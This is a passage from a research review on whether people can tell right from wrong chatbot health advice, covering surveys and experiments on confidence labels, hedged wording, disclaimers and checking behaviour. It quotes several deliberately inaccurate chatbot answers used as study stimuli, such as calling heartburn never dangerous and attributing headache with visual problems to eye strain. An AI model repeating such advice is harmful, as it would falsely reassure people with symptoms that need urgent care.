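The table gives the share of participants who agreed or disagreed that each answer was accurate. The rest were neutral. The last column shows discrimination, estimated from these percentages by the same method as for the GPT-3 answers.

| Problem | Two accurate answers: agreed | Inaccurate answer: agreed | Inaccurate answer: disagreed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
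| Chest pain | 79%, 87% | 27% | 42% | 1.6 |
| Rash | 65%, 86% | 22% | 58% | 1.5 |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 80%, 70% | 36% | 42% | 1.0 |
| Heartburn | 73%, 76% | 11% | 77% | 1.9 |
| Child with high fever | 75%, 62% | 17% | 71% | 1.4 |

Overall, participants accepted 865 of 1,150 accurate answers (75%) and 130 of 575 inaccurate ones (23%). Their acceptance threshold therefore lay 0.68 standard deviations below the middle of the curve for accurate answers and 0.75 above the middle of the curve for inaccurate ones. The threshold falls between the two middles, so the distances add up:

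d′ = 0.68 + 0.75 ≈ 1.4.

If neutral responses count as acceptance, d′ is 1.3, so counting them differently hardly changes the result. By the same calculation as before, people would accept only the accurate answer in about 58% of pairs and only the inaccurate one in about 6%, which gives a gamma of about .8.

These people did far better than the readers of GPT-3's subtler errors, whose d′ was about 0.5. They also set their threshold about midway between the two kinds of answer, whereas the earlier readers accepted nearly everything. The wording of the question may have helped, since "accurate" directs attention to the content more than "valid" does.

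Like the earlier estimates, these come from pooled figures. Unlike the GPT-3 study, though, the survey included both accurate and inaccurate answers to each problem, so general wariness about a subject cannot explain why people preferred the accurate ones. The survey used only five errors, so it gives a good idea of how people respond to those but much less idea of how they would respond to others. The spread in d′ from 1.0 to 1.9 suggests that the choice of error matters a great deal.

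### Heartburn and headache

The error people caught most often was the advice on heartburn: "That's nothing to worry about—just ignore it. Heartburn is never dangerous." A reader needs very little medical knowledge to reject this. One exception is enough to make "never" false, and "just ignore it" is a strange reply to someone asking for help with a recurring problem. The answer also ends by warning that it is no substitute for a professional opinion, which is inconsistent with the claim that there is nothing to worry about. Such inconsistencies can help readers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong AI answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

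Participants most often missed the error in the advice on a headache with visual disturbance. The chatbot said "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration" and suggested rest and water. Nothing in this looks wrong, since eye strain is a recognised cause of headache, but *Ametropia in children with headache* also lists glaucoma and giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries. NHS inform's *Headaches*, a Scottish public information page, tells people who have a headache and new visual problems to phone 999 or go to an emergency department. The advice is dangerous mainly because it leaves out this warning, and only a reader who already knows the warning can notice it is missing.

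Many people don't know that sudden vision problems or a sudden severe headache can be signs of stroke. *Knowledge of stroke warning signs, attitudes to emergency activation, and help-seeking practices* (2026) surveyed 600 adults in one hospital's catchment area. Seventy per cent recognised sudden difficulty speaking as a sign of stroke, but only 30% recognised sudden vision problems and 25% a sudden severe headache. A US survey, *Predictors of stroke literacy among African Americans*, found more knowledge overall but a similar gap. Ninety per cent recognised numbness or weakness, compared with 54% for sudden trouble seeing in one eye and 55% for severe headache. Neither sample resembles the mostly European participants of the chatbot survey, so the figures show only that fewer people recognise these two signs than the best-known ones.

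The results for these two answers fit the second prediction, that readers catch errors only when they know something that contradicts them. But Denecke and Gabarron did not measure what participants knew about either condition, so this is not a proper test of the prediction. The two answers also differed in bluntness, and "probably just eye strain" may be true of some people with headaches, while "never dangerous" is false.

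The chest pain result is harder to explain. Most adults presumably know that chest pain can mean a heart attack, yet only 42% rejected the inaccurate advice about it, and 31% were neutral. People caught the heartburn error most often, and the chest pain error was one of the two they caught least. This does not fit Denecke and Gabarron's own suggestion that false reassurance is easier to detect for problems widely recognised as serious, such as chest pain and fever in children, than for rashes and heartburn. The result is consistent with the second prediction, which treats knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for catching an error. However, it shows that the prediction is of little use for readers who have the knowledge.

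All participants saw the exchanges in the same order, and the inaccurate answers were numbers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. If the numbers follow the order of presentation, each error came straight after an accurate answer to the same problem. For example, participants would have read that chest pain could be a heart attack and that the user should call emergency services, and then seen the wrong advice. A reader who knew nothing about chest pain could have caught the error by comparing the two answers. Real users usually see one answer, so the survey may overestimate how well they would spot errors. Participants may also have grown more suspicious over time. More than 70% rejected each of the last two errors, compared with 42% to 58% for the first three, though the difference could equally come from the topics.

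Self-rated health literacy had no significant association with trust (p = .23). This does not rule out the second prediction, that people who know more about health should catch more errors, because the analysis tested only whether people with higher self-rated literacy trusted the 15 answers more or less on average. If knowledge makes people trust wrong answers less and right answers more, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers report no test of whether accuracy affected trust more among people with higher literacy. The literacy measure was also crude, since participants only rated how confident they felt about understanding health information, and 100 of the 115 chose "very" or "somewhat" confident.

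### Tone and the willingness to follow advice

If people use tone as a cue, they should trust advice more when it sounds confident. The table below averages Denecke and Gabarron's results by accuracy and wording. Both rating columns use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Type of answer | Sounds confident | Would follow it | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident wording (5 answers) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 74% |
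| Accurate, tentative wording (5) | 5.3 | 5.2 | 76% |
| Inaccurate, confident wording (3) | 4.0 | 2.6 | 17% |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording (2) | 4.1 | 3.7 | 31% |

Participants' ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded were almost unrelated to its wording but strongly related to whether it was right. They gave the flat statement that heartburn is never dangerous an average of 4.0 for confidence, well below all the tentative but accurate answers. The most likely explanation is that people judged the content first and let that affect their rating of the tone. Confidence ratings also varied more from person to person for the five wrong answers than for any of the accurate ones, as expected if some people rated the wording and others the advice. Researchers who ask about tone after people have read the content therefore cannot assume that the ratings measure a cue those people used.

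Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tentative phrasing may not be enough to convey uncertainty. They may be right, but they did not check that the answers labelled tentative were more tentative than the others. In written comments, some participants complained that words such as "probably" and "maybe" reduced their confidence, which suggests that the phrasing did convey uncertainty. This evidence is also weak, because the researchers had two small language models sort the comments into themes and did not compare the results with human coding.

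People rejected the tentative inaccurate answers 42% of the time and the confident inaccurate ones 69% of the time. A hedge might make an error easier to accept because a weaker claim is less clearly false. But the two tentative errors were about chest pain and headache, and the three confident ones were about rash, heartburn and fever, so the survey cannot separate the effect of tone from that of topic. Experiments that change only the expressed confidence are better evidence of its effect.

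The results limit the first prediction, that confidence follows ease of reading. The experiment did not measure ease, but the answers quoted in the paper are all short and plain, and people still trusted the wrong ones much less.

There is also little sign that people noticed errors and went along with them anyway. Apart from one near-tie, people were more willing to follow the inaccurate answers that more of them thought were accurate. Average willingness ranged from 2.4 for the heartburn advice to about 3.7 for the advice on headache and chest pain. Because these are stated intentions about imaginary problems, they show that people's plans agreed with their judgements, but not that their actions would. Someone with real chest pain, for example, may want very much to believe that it is nothing.

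### Disclaimers

A standard disclaimer appears under both right and wrong answers, so it does not indicate which answers are wrong. In the Nelson-Narens model, it might raise readers' threshold for accepting an answer, but it should not help them tell right answers from wrong ones unless it prompts them to check.

The survey provides little evidence about the effect of disclaimers, because only one of the five inaccurate answers, the one on heartburn, had one. After reading it, 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. But 88% said the same after the inaccurate chest pain advice, which had no disclaimer, and only 50% did after an accurate answer about a rash, which had one. The disclaimers also varied in wording, with some stating that the chatbot could not diagnose and others advising the user to consult a healthcare provider. The 41% reported for the inaccurate fever advice,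 which had no disclaimer, must be a mistake. The paper also states that no more than 21% were neutral and no more than 16% disagreed, which would leave at least 22% of participants unaccounted for.

For the chest pain advice, 88% of participants would have sought a second opinion, but only 42% thought the advice was inaccurate. At least 46% would therefore have checked it without having judged it wrong, which makes missing the error less dangerous for them.

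Chatbots now rarely warn that they are not medical professionals, but they usually still advise people to see one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined successive models' answers to 500 common medical questions. The share of answers explicitly stating that the model was not a medical professional fell from 26.3% for a 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The study did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and referral patterns for medical advice across urgency levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues) found such advice in 97% of 908 answers from four models, with more explicit advice for more urgent problems. In *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 41 models, 85% of answers to mental health questions recommended a professional and 11% carried a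 disclaimer. Advice to see a doctor gives people something to do, so it may affect control even if it does nothing for monitoring.

Experiments on general warnings have mostly found weak effects or a general loss of trust. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), participants read a one-sided economics article by ChatGPT. Adding ChatGPT's own line about checking important information changed neither their trust in AI nor how much the article influenced their reasoning. A longer passage explaining why AI text can be wrong reduced trust in AI, but people still relied on the article about as much. *Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) found no difference between a basic disclaimer and none. Longer disclaimers raised the credibility of the text whether they described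 AI's strengths or its limitations.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test on health questions, compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards that explained particular risks and gave an example of each. Among 500 US adults, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer alone and 2.73 with the cards. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI (3.85, against 3.97 without them). Everyone read the same five ChatGPT answers, and nobody had to pick out a wrong one, so the lower trust could mean that people would reject more good advice along with the bad.

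Studies that include both right and wrong advice have had mixed results. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice from an AI that made mistakes. The instruction improved d′ in only one of four experiments. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that labelling science texts as AI-generated made correct texts seem less credible and false ones more credible.

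Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a more encouraging result. Their 400 participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. On logic problems from the US law school admission test, a fixed reminder to verify the advice made people more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. The reminder brought no such improvement when people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar from photographs.

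One possible reason is that a logic problem contains everything a person needs to check the answer, while a photograph of a jar hides most of the beans. A layperson judging a wrong answer about a headache is closer to someone looking at the jar, because the answer doesn't include the fact that new visual problems need urgent care.

Specific corrections do supply the missing knowledge. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, a rebuttal of the article's claims reduced the article's influence, and combining the rebuttal with the earlier warning about AI eliminated that influence. The second prediction implies this result, but someone has to know that an answer is wrong before they can write the correction.

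## Experiments: confidence labels, hedged wording and longer explanations

A chatbot that marked its own doubtful answers could help readers before anyone had written a correction. In the Nelson-Narens model, the mark would be another cue for monitoring, useful only if it appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The two largest experiments that marked individual answers placed the marks regardless of whether the answers were right, so they show how readers respond to marks but not how much accurate marks could help.

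### Confidence labels

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some people saw the answer alone. Others also saw a text label or speech bubble giving high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how accurate the answer was and how much they would trust the chatbot. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

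The two labetalol answers were a good test of whether people can spot an error in fluent text, because they were identical except for the numbers. The right answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Both ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional.

Across the three topics, people rated the right answers 3.78 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. The table shows average ratings among the roughly 4,100 people who saw a signal of high or low confidence.

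| What people saw | Perceived accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |
| High-confidence signal | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence signal | 3.62 |
| Gardening answer | 3.73 |
| Mathematical answer | 3.75 |
| Medical answer | 3.60 |

Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence signals without regard to whether the answers were correct, yet a high-confidence signal raised people's ratings as much as a correct answer did.

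The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers did not differ detectably between topics. If the medical answers had the same gap, people rated the right dose at about 3.7 and a dose five times too high at about 3.5, both between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate".

A gap of 0.16 standard deviations corresponds roughly to a d′ of 0.16, compared with about 0.5 for the readers of GPT-3's answers and 1.4 for the survey with plain errors. At a d′ of 0.16, a person who sees a right answer will rate it higher than another person rates a wrong one only about 55% of the time. Individual readers may be somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because each person rated a single answer and differences in how people use a five-point scale add noise to the comparison.

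Trust was even less sensitive to accuracy. Before people learned whether an answer was right, they trusted right answers more than wrong ones by 0.08 standard deviations. Afterwards, among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. People evidently cared whether the answer was right, so their earlier trust in wrong answers is better explained by a failure to notice the errors than by indifference.

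The choice of indicator explained less than half a percent of the variation in any of the ratings people gave before the reveal. Trust was slightly higher with text labels and source icons than with percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively, but this may not be an improvement because the comparison averages over right and wrong answers. People who saw sources together with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt gave the highest ratings when asked whether they had enough information to judge the answer, but there was no sign that they judged it any better.

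People were more sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Their trust in these answers was 0.25 standard deviations lower than in the gardening answers and 0.15 lower than in the mathematical ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence signals also had weaker effects on medical answers, but they found no such difference when they tested perceived accuracy.

The only medical question was about one drug, which limits what these results show about medicine in general. Few laypeople know the dose of labetalol, and they might be better at noticing an error that contradicts something familiar. The lower ratings could reflect caution about health, unfamiliarity with the drug or some feature of this answer.

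### What people think a confidence figure means

Before the experiment, the same researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of confidence indicators. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during the interview.

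These differences affect what a reader does next. Suppose the labetalol answer is labelled 85% confident. A reader who takes this to mean a 15% chance that the dose is wrong should check before taking the drug. A reader who takes it to mean that most of the answer is sound but some detail may be wrong might not think to doubt the dose. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". In the model's terms, a label meant to help monitoring would then stop the reader from exercising control, in this case by checking the answer.

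Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but participants in the experiment trusted percentages less than any other indicator. The eight young people interviewed are too few to show how common these views are, but enough to show that readers can interpret the same label differently.

### Hedged wording

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test in which people could act on their doubts by consulting any source they liked. The 404 US participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

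One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction (77.6% and 67.9%), but not statistically significant ones. People without AI were right 74.2% of the time and spent about half a minute less on each question. They searched the internet themselves for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the unhedged group. The AI was wrong half the time, and people using a more accurate one could well do better than people without AI.

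How a hedge placed at random could make people more accurate is not obvious. To explore this, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows their results converted to rates of agreement with the AI, and adds d′, which they did not calculate. For the group without AI, "agreement" means independently giving the answer the AI would have given.

| Group and type of answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ |
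|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 35% | 1.1 |
| AI without hedges | 89% | 67% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 56% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 67% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% | 0.9 |

Kim and colleagues point out that hedging an answer did little harm when the AI was right and helped people more when it was wrong. In the first-person group, agreement fell by 3 percentage points for right answers and 8 for wrong ones. But nearly everyone was already agreeing with the right answers, and when agreement is that high, a stricter threshold changes fewer verdicts. Discrimination measured by d′, which accounts for this, was the same for hedged and unhedged answers in the first-person group and worse for hedged answers in the impersonal group. Hedging an answer seems to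 have made people stricter about that answer without making them better at telling whether it was right.

People who saw some first-person hedges discriminated better on all the answers, hedged or not, than people who never saw one. Perhaps an occasional hedge made them warier of the whole system and more willing to look things up. They reported searching the internet and reading the linked sources more than the unhedged group did, but neither difference was significant. Part of the gain may also be due to chance, because the split into right and wrong answers was exploratory and used four questions of each kind.

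The hedges affected how people rated the AI. In the first-person group, average confidence in its answers was 3.44 out of 5 when it hedged and 3.88 when it did not. But people's confidence in their own final answers averaged between 4.22 and 4.34 in all four groups, although accuracy ranged from 64% to 74%. The people whom the unhedged AI had misled most often were about as sure of their answers as everyone else.

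First-person hedges may have worked better because people understood them differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. A reader who thinks the question is hard for everyone has less reason to look for a better answer elsewhere. A few people in the two groups thought the hedges were there to avoid liability, and hedges read that way give no reason to doubt the answer.

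### Showing a model's own uncertainty

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used a similar design but replaced the random hedges with a model's own estimates of its uncertainty. Their 192 US participants, nearly all graduates, answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of its answers were wrong. People could open links or search the web before deciding.

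One group saw no estimates. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each argument for or against the conclusion. A fourth saw red shading on the words the model was least certain about.

None of the displays made people more accurate. The group without estimates was right 66% of the time, and the others were right 62% to 65% of the time. Red shading increased agreement with the AI from 82% to 88% when the AI was right and from 47% to 58% when it was wrong. People were therefore about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones with or without the shading (d′ was about 1.0 in both groups). Shading had the same effect as lowering the threshold for accepting an answer, whereas a warning should raise it.

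One reason may be that the shading showed how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the claim was to be true. A model can split its probability between two harmless synonyms, yet assign a high probability to a wrong dose. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on individual words reassure readers about the rest of the text.

People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no estimates, but they opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The researchers think people may have used the scores as a substitute for checking, much like the interviewee who took high confidence to mean that the system had verified its answer. But the diagram also showed the arguments, so people may have felt they had read enough.

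These results leave open whether good uncertainty estimates would work. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reproduce what current systems would show, so they did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores. They note that these systems' scores are often overconfident.

### Longer explanations

If people judge an answer by how it sounds, an explanation may make them more confident just by being longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with exam-style multiple-choice questions and trivia. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right.

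In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations of three lengths that opened with wording of low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Longer texts had a similar effect on Glenberg's students, although a longer explanation is usually more work to read. People may take length as a sign of effort or knowledge, which would make it a separate cue from processing ease, and the two cues can conflict.

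The same experiment also shows that an informative signal can help people judge a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured each model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". When the wording matched this confidence, so that a doubtful answer came with doubtful wording, people's estimates were closer to the true accuracy, and people were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

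Wording therefore improved discrimination here, whereas in Kim's experiment a hedge on a given answer did not. The obvious difference is that Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, while the wording here followed a measure that carried information about correctness. The questions were also favourable. The researchers chose ones on which the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. If a model's confidence is high on nearly every question, wording matched to it will hardly vary and readers will learn little from it.

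### Does a chatbot's stated confidence track accuracy in medicine?

A useful confidence figure needs good discrimination, meaning it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If readers take the number literally, it also needs good calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person discriminates perfectly, but anyone who read "99%" on a wrong answer would accept it.

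The evidence from medicine is limited. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial cases that varied in how strongly the symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression. Some cases included conflicting evidence and others left out important information. Nazzal gave each case to GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, with three versions of the instructions. The model produced a diagnosis and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

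On the 108 trials with a correct answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time but its average confidence was 78%, so it was underconfident overall. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time, where 50% would be no better than chance. On the bell-curve assumptions used above, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6. This is far better than people managed with GPT-3's answers, so readers could in principle gain a lot from seeing the model's confidence.

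But the estimate depends on only seven errors, all from cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline. Five came from the nine trials that mixed this evidence with signs of depression. The model was right in 44% of those nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Its confidence averaged 76% when it was right and 70% when it was wrong, a difference few readers would notice. Missing information lowered the model's confidence by about five points, while conflicting information had no detectable effect.

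The figure was least reliable for patients whose symptoms fit two diagnoses, who need a warning more than patients with textbook cases do. It is unclear whether this would hold for other diseases. Nazzal tested one choice between two diagnoses, whereas people ask chatbots open questions and often leave out symptoms they don't realize matter.

More capable models did not always give more informative confidence. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers less well (79%, against 87% for nano in the same comparison). GPT-5 reached 92%. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so harder cases would be needed to test how well its confidence separates right from wrong answers. Its average confidence was only 79%, which would have made readers doubt correct answers.

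Servajean and Servajean warn against comparing models on such figures alone, because a model that is better at a task also has more information for judging its answers. They recommend meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ shows how much of the available information the confidence ratings reflect. The ratio is normally at most 1.

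They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. All the ratios were above 0.5 but below the ceiling. On one task, the Mistral model used essentially only two points of a five-point confidence scale. Nazzal's exploratory estimate for GPT-4.1 nano was lower, at 0.31, but it was based on so few errors that it could easily be wrong.

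Nazzal cites other medical studies with less encouraging results. Griot and colleagues (2025) found that models often failed to recognise when a medical question had no correct option or could not be answered. Savage and colleagues found that stated confidence can overestimate reliability in diagnosis and treatment. On this evidence, stated confidence in medicine carries some information about accuracy but is not good enough to take at face value.

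A confidence figure also might not reveal that an answer leaves out something important. The dangerous headache answer in Denecke and Gabarron's survey said the cause was probably eye strain and left out the warning about new visual problems. A high confidence figure for eye strain could be accurate for headaches in general, but the answer would still be dangerous for the person who needed the warning.

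### Messages about the risks of chatbots

Like a disclaimer, a general message about chatbots cannot help people identify which answer to doubt unless it explains what to look for. Zhou and colleagues tested risk cards meant to do this by explaining what was inappropriate about a chatbot's reply in an example conversation.

The four versions of the cards described either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of what causes those risks in the models. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Explaining the causes had no clear additional effect (p = .071).

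The cards also reduced people's preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment. They had no detectable effect on that preference for emotional companionship or advice on a healthy lifestyle. This is a sort of discrimination between uses rather than between answers, but it could still protect people if they avoid chatbots for the questions on which errors do the most harm.

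In exploratory tests, trust fell more among people who knew less about AI. Among those who knew more, the cards were associated with greater confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. This would make sense if people need some knowledge before they can use a warning to make a judgement. However, Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with two questions and ran 15 such tests, so one or two of the differences could be due to chance.

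### Predictions 1 and 5

The first prediction was that confidence follows ease of reading even when accuracy does not. Warren's experiment supports half of it, with clearer evidence than the GPT-3 study. The right and wrong doses appeared in the same sentences, so neither answer was easier to read, and identifying the wrong one did not depend on physicians' disputed ratings. Across the whole experiment, people rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones, and there was no sign that the medical answers were an exception.

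The other half of the prediction is that a change in ease should change confidence, and none of these experiments tested it directly. They do show that confidence responds to cues unrelated to accuracy, including a random label, a random hedge and a longer explanation. This agrees with Koriat's account of how people infer what they know, but it does not show that ease in particular affects confidence. Villavicencio's red shading comes closest to a test. Some participants complained that it was distracting and made the text harder to read, yet the group that saw it agreed with the AI more often. The shading also appeared to show where the model was uncertain, so it changed more than ease. Still, the result is slight evidence against the idea that ease outweighs other cues.

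The fifth prediction was that the stakes and consequences of a decision change the acceptance threshold but not discrimination. Warren's participants rated medical answers lower than the others and were no better at separating right from wrong, as the prediction implies. But the topics differed in much more than their stakes, and participants had nothing to lose by trusting a wrong dose. The low-confidence signals produced the same pattern, lowering ratings of right and wrong answers alike, but this shows the threshold moving in response to a cue rather than to possible losses.

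Kim's results also fit the prediction. Hedging a given answer changed how readily people accepted it but not how well they judged it. The group that saw first-person hedges did judge better overall, but the prediction applies only to readers who have nothing but the text, and these readers could look things up. The improvement that Steyvers and colleagues found does not contradict the prediction either, because wording matched to a model's confidence gives readers new information about the answer.

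In a direct test, two groups would see the same right and wrong answers, mistakes would have worse consequences for one group, and neither group could check the answers. None of these researchers ran such a test, so support for the fifth prediction is still indirect.

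## Experiments: when people check an answer and when they stop

Most experiments with wrong AI answers record whether people accepted the answers, but not what they did before deciding. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, separates three steps: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. Nearly every study measured the effect on the decision, but few measured suspicion, so researchers have mostly had to infer it from what people decided. There is therefore little direct evidence on the third prediction, that people check the answers they doubt and leave the rest unchecked.

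### Thinking aloud with a chatbot

Researchers can observe doubts and checks by asking people to say what they are thinking. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 adults aged 21 to 78, four of whom had never used an AI chatbot. Each participant read two of six health scenarios, such as migraines or high blood pressure, imagined being in each situation, and used a GPT-4o chatbot to look for information.

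The answers were often long, and participants judged them without reading everything. Six looked at the first few lines to see whether the chatbot had restated their question correctly, and trusted the rest more if it had. Five concentrated on bold headings or highlighted phrases, and four went straight to the closing summary. Three scanned for words such as "doctor" or "blood test", which they took as a sign that they should act. Four of the older participants assumed the chatbot had misunderstood them when it used unfamiliar medical terms. They lost confidence in the answer and often rewrote their question.

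These cues are more useful for finding the main point, or for seeing whether the chatbot understood the question, than for spotting errors. A wrong answer can restate the question accurately and end with a neat summary. Rewriting the question is a form of control, but it only produces another answer from the same chatbot.

Participants also had ways of checking the chatbot. Five wanted to test it before giving it personal details, and some opened with questions they could already answer, such as "what are migraines?" Five compared its answers with familiar health websites such as Mayo Clinic and WebMD. Three asked for references, but some of the sources were research papers they could not follow or sites they did not know.

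A trial question tests the chatbot's general reliability, probably on an easy topic, since the person already knows the answer. The result may change how readily they accept later answers, but it doesn't show which of those answers is wrong. People can find a wrong answer by comparing it with a health website.

Four participants had a rule to stop consulting the chatbot once it brought up medications or tests. This rule could prevent harm even if they never noticed an error, because it depends on the subject rather than on whether the answer seems right.

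Before the session, participants completed a 19-item questionnaire on how well they monitor and regulate their own thinking, and scored 16 on average. Yet they reported a lot of trouble judging the answers. One said, "It sounds so sure, but I don't know if it's right." Ramesh and colleagues point out that the questionnaire scores didn't reflect these difficulties. The two results are compatible, though. Someone who realises that they can't tell whether an answer is right is monitoring themselves well but lacks medical knowledge, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

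The study is a limited test of the third prediction. The researchers did not plant errors or report how many answers were wrong, so the results can't show whether the checks worked. Having to explain their thoughts to an interviewer may also have made people more careful than they would be alone.

### Recording checks on right and wrong answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, controlled which answers were wrong and recorded which websites people visited. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The questions tested general knowledge, not health; one asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, all with links to sources. Participants could ask the chatbot further questions, click a button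 that opened a Google search, or use any other source.

On each question, 62% to 64% of participants opened at least one web page, 54% to 56% opened a page that was not an AI tool, and 18% to 25% opened another chatbot or an AI-generated search summary.

Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. For all six questions, 82 participants opened a page that was not an AI tool, while 63 never did and the other 54 did for some questions. If everyone had had the same 55% chance of checking each answer, about six people would have checked all six and about two would have checked none.

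The table shows how each factor was related to opening such a page. It converts the researchers' estimates into odds, which are the chance of checking divided by the chance of not checking. A figure of 1 means no relationship.

| Factor | Odds of checking multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots (by one standard deviation) | 0.07 | < .001 |
| Thinking the question harder for the chatbot (same) | 1.5 | .007 |
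| More familiarity with the topic (same) | 0.75 | .12 |
| More knowledge of AI terms (same) | 1.8 | .20 |
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 0.55 | .50 |
| Right answer instead of wrong | 1.02 | .92 |

Participants were just as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. This doesn't count against the third prediction, because people can check selectively only if something makes them doubt the wrong answers more. These participants had little basis for such doubt, since they rated their familiarity with the topics at about 2 out of 7. The result is what we would expect from the second prediction, that readers catch errors only where they have conflicting knowledge.

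A better test of the third prediction is whether people checked when they felt doubt. The closest measure of doubt is their rating of how hard each question was for the chatbot. People did check more when they thought a question was hard for it, but this rating was much more weakly related to checking than general trust was. Large differences between people also remained after allowing for trust and the other factors. Yazan and colleagues did not report the shares, but by the usual calculation for this kind of model, about 90% of the remaining variation was between people and only 10% was between one person's answers to different questions.

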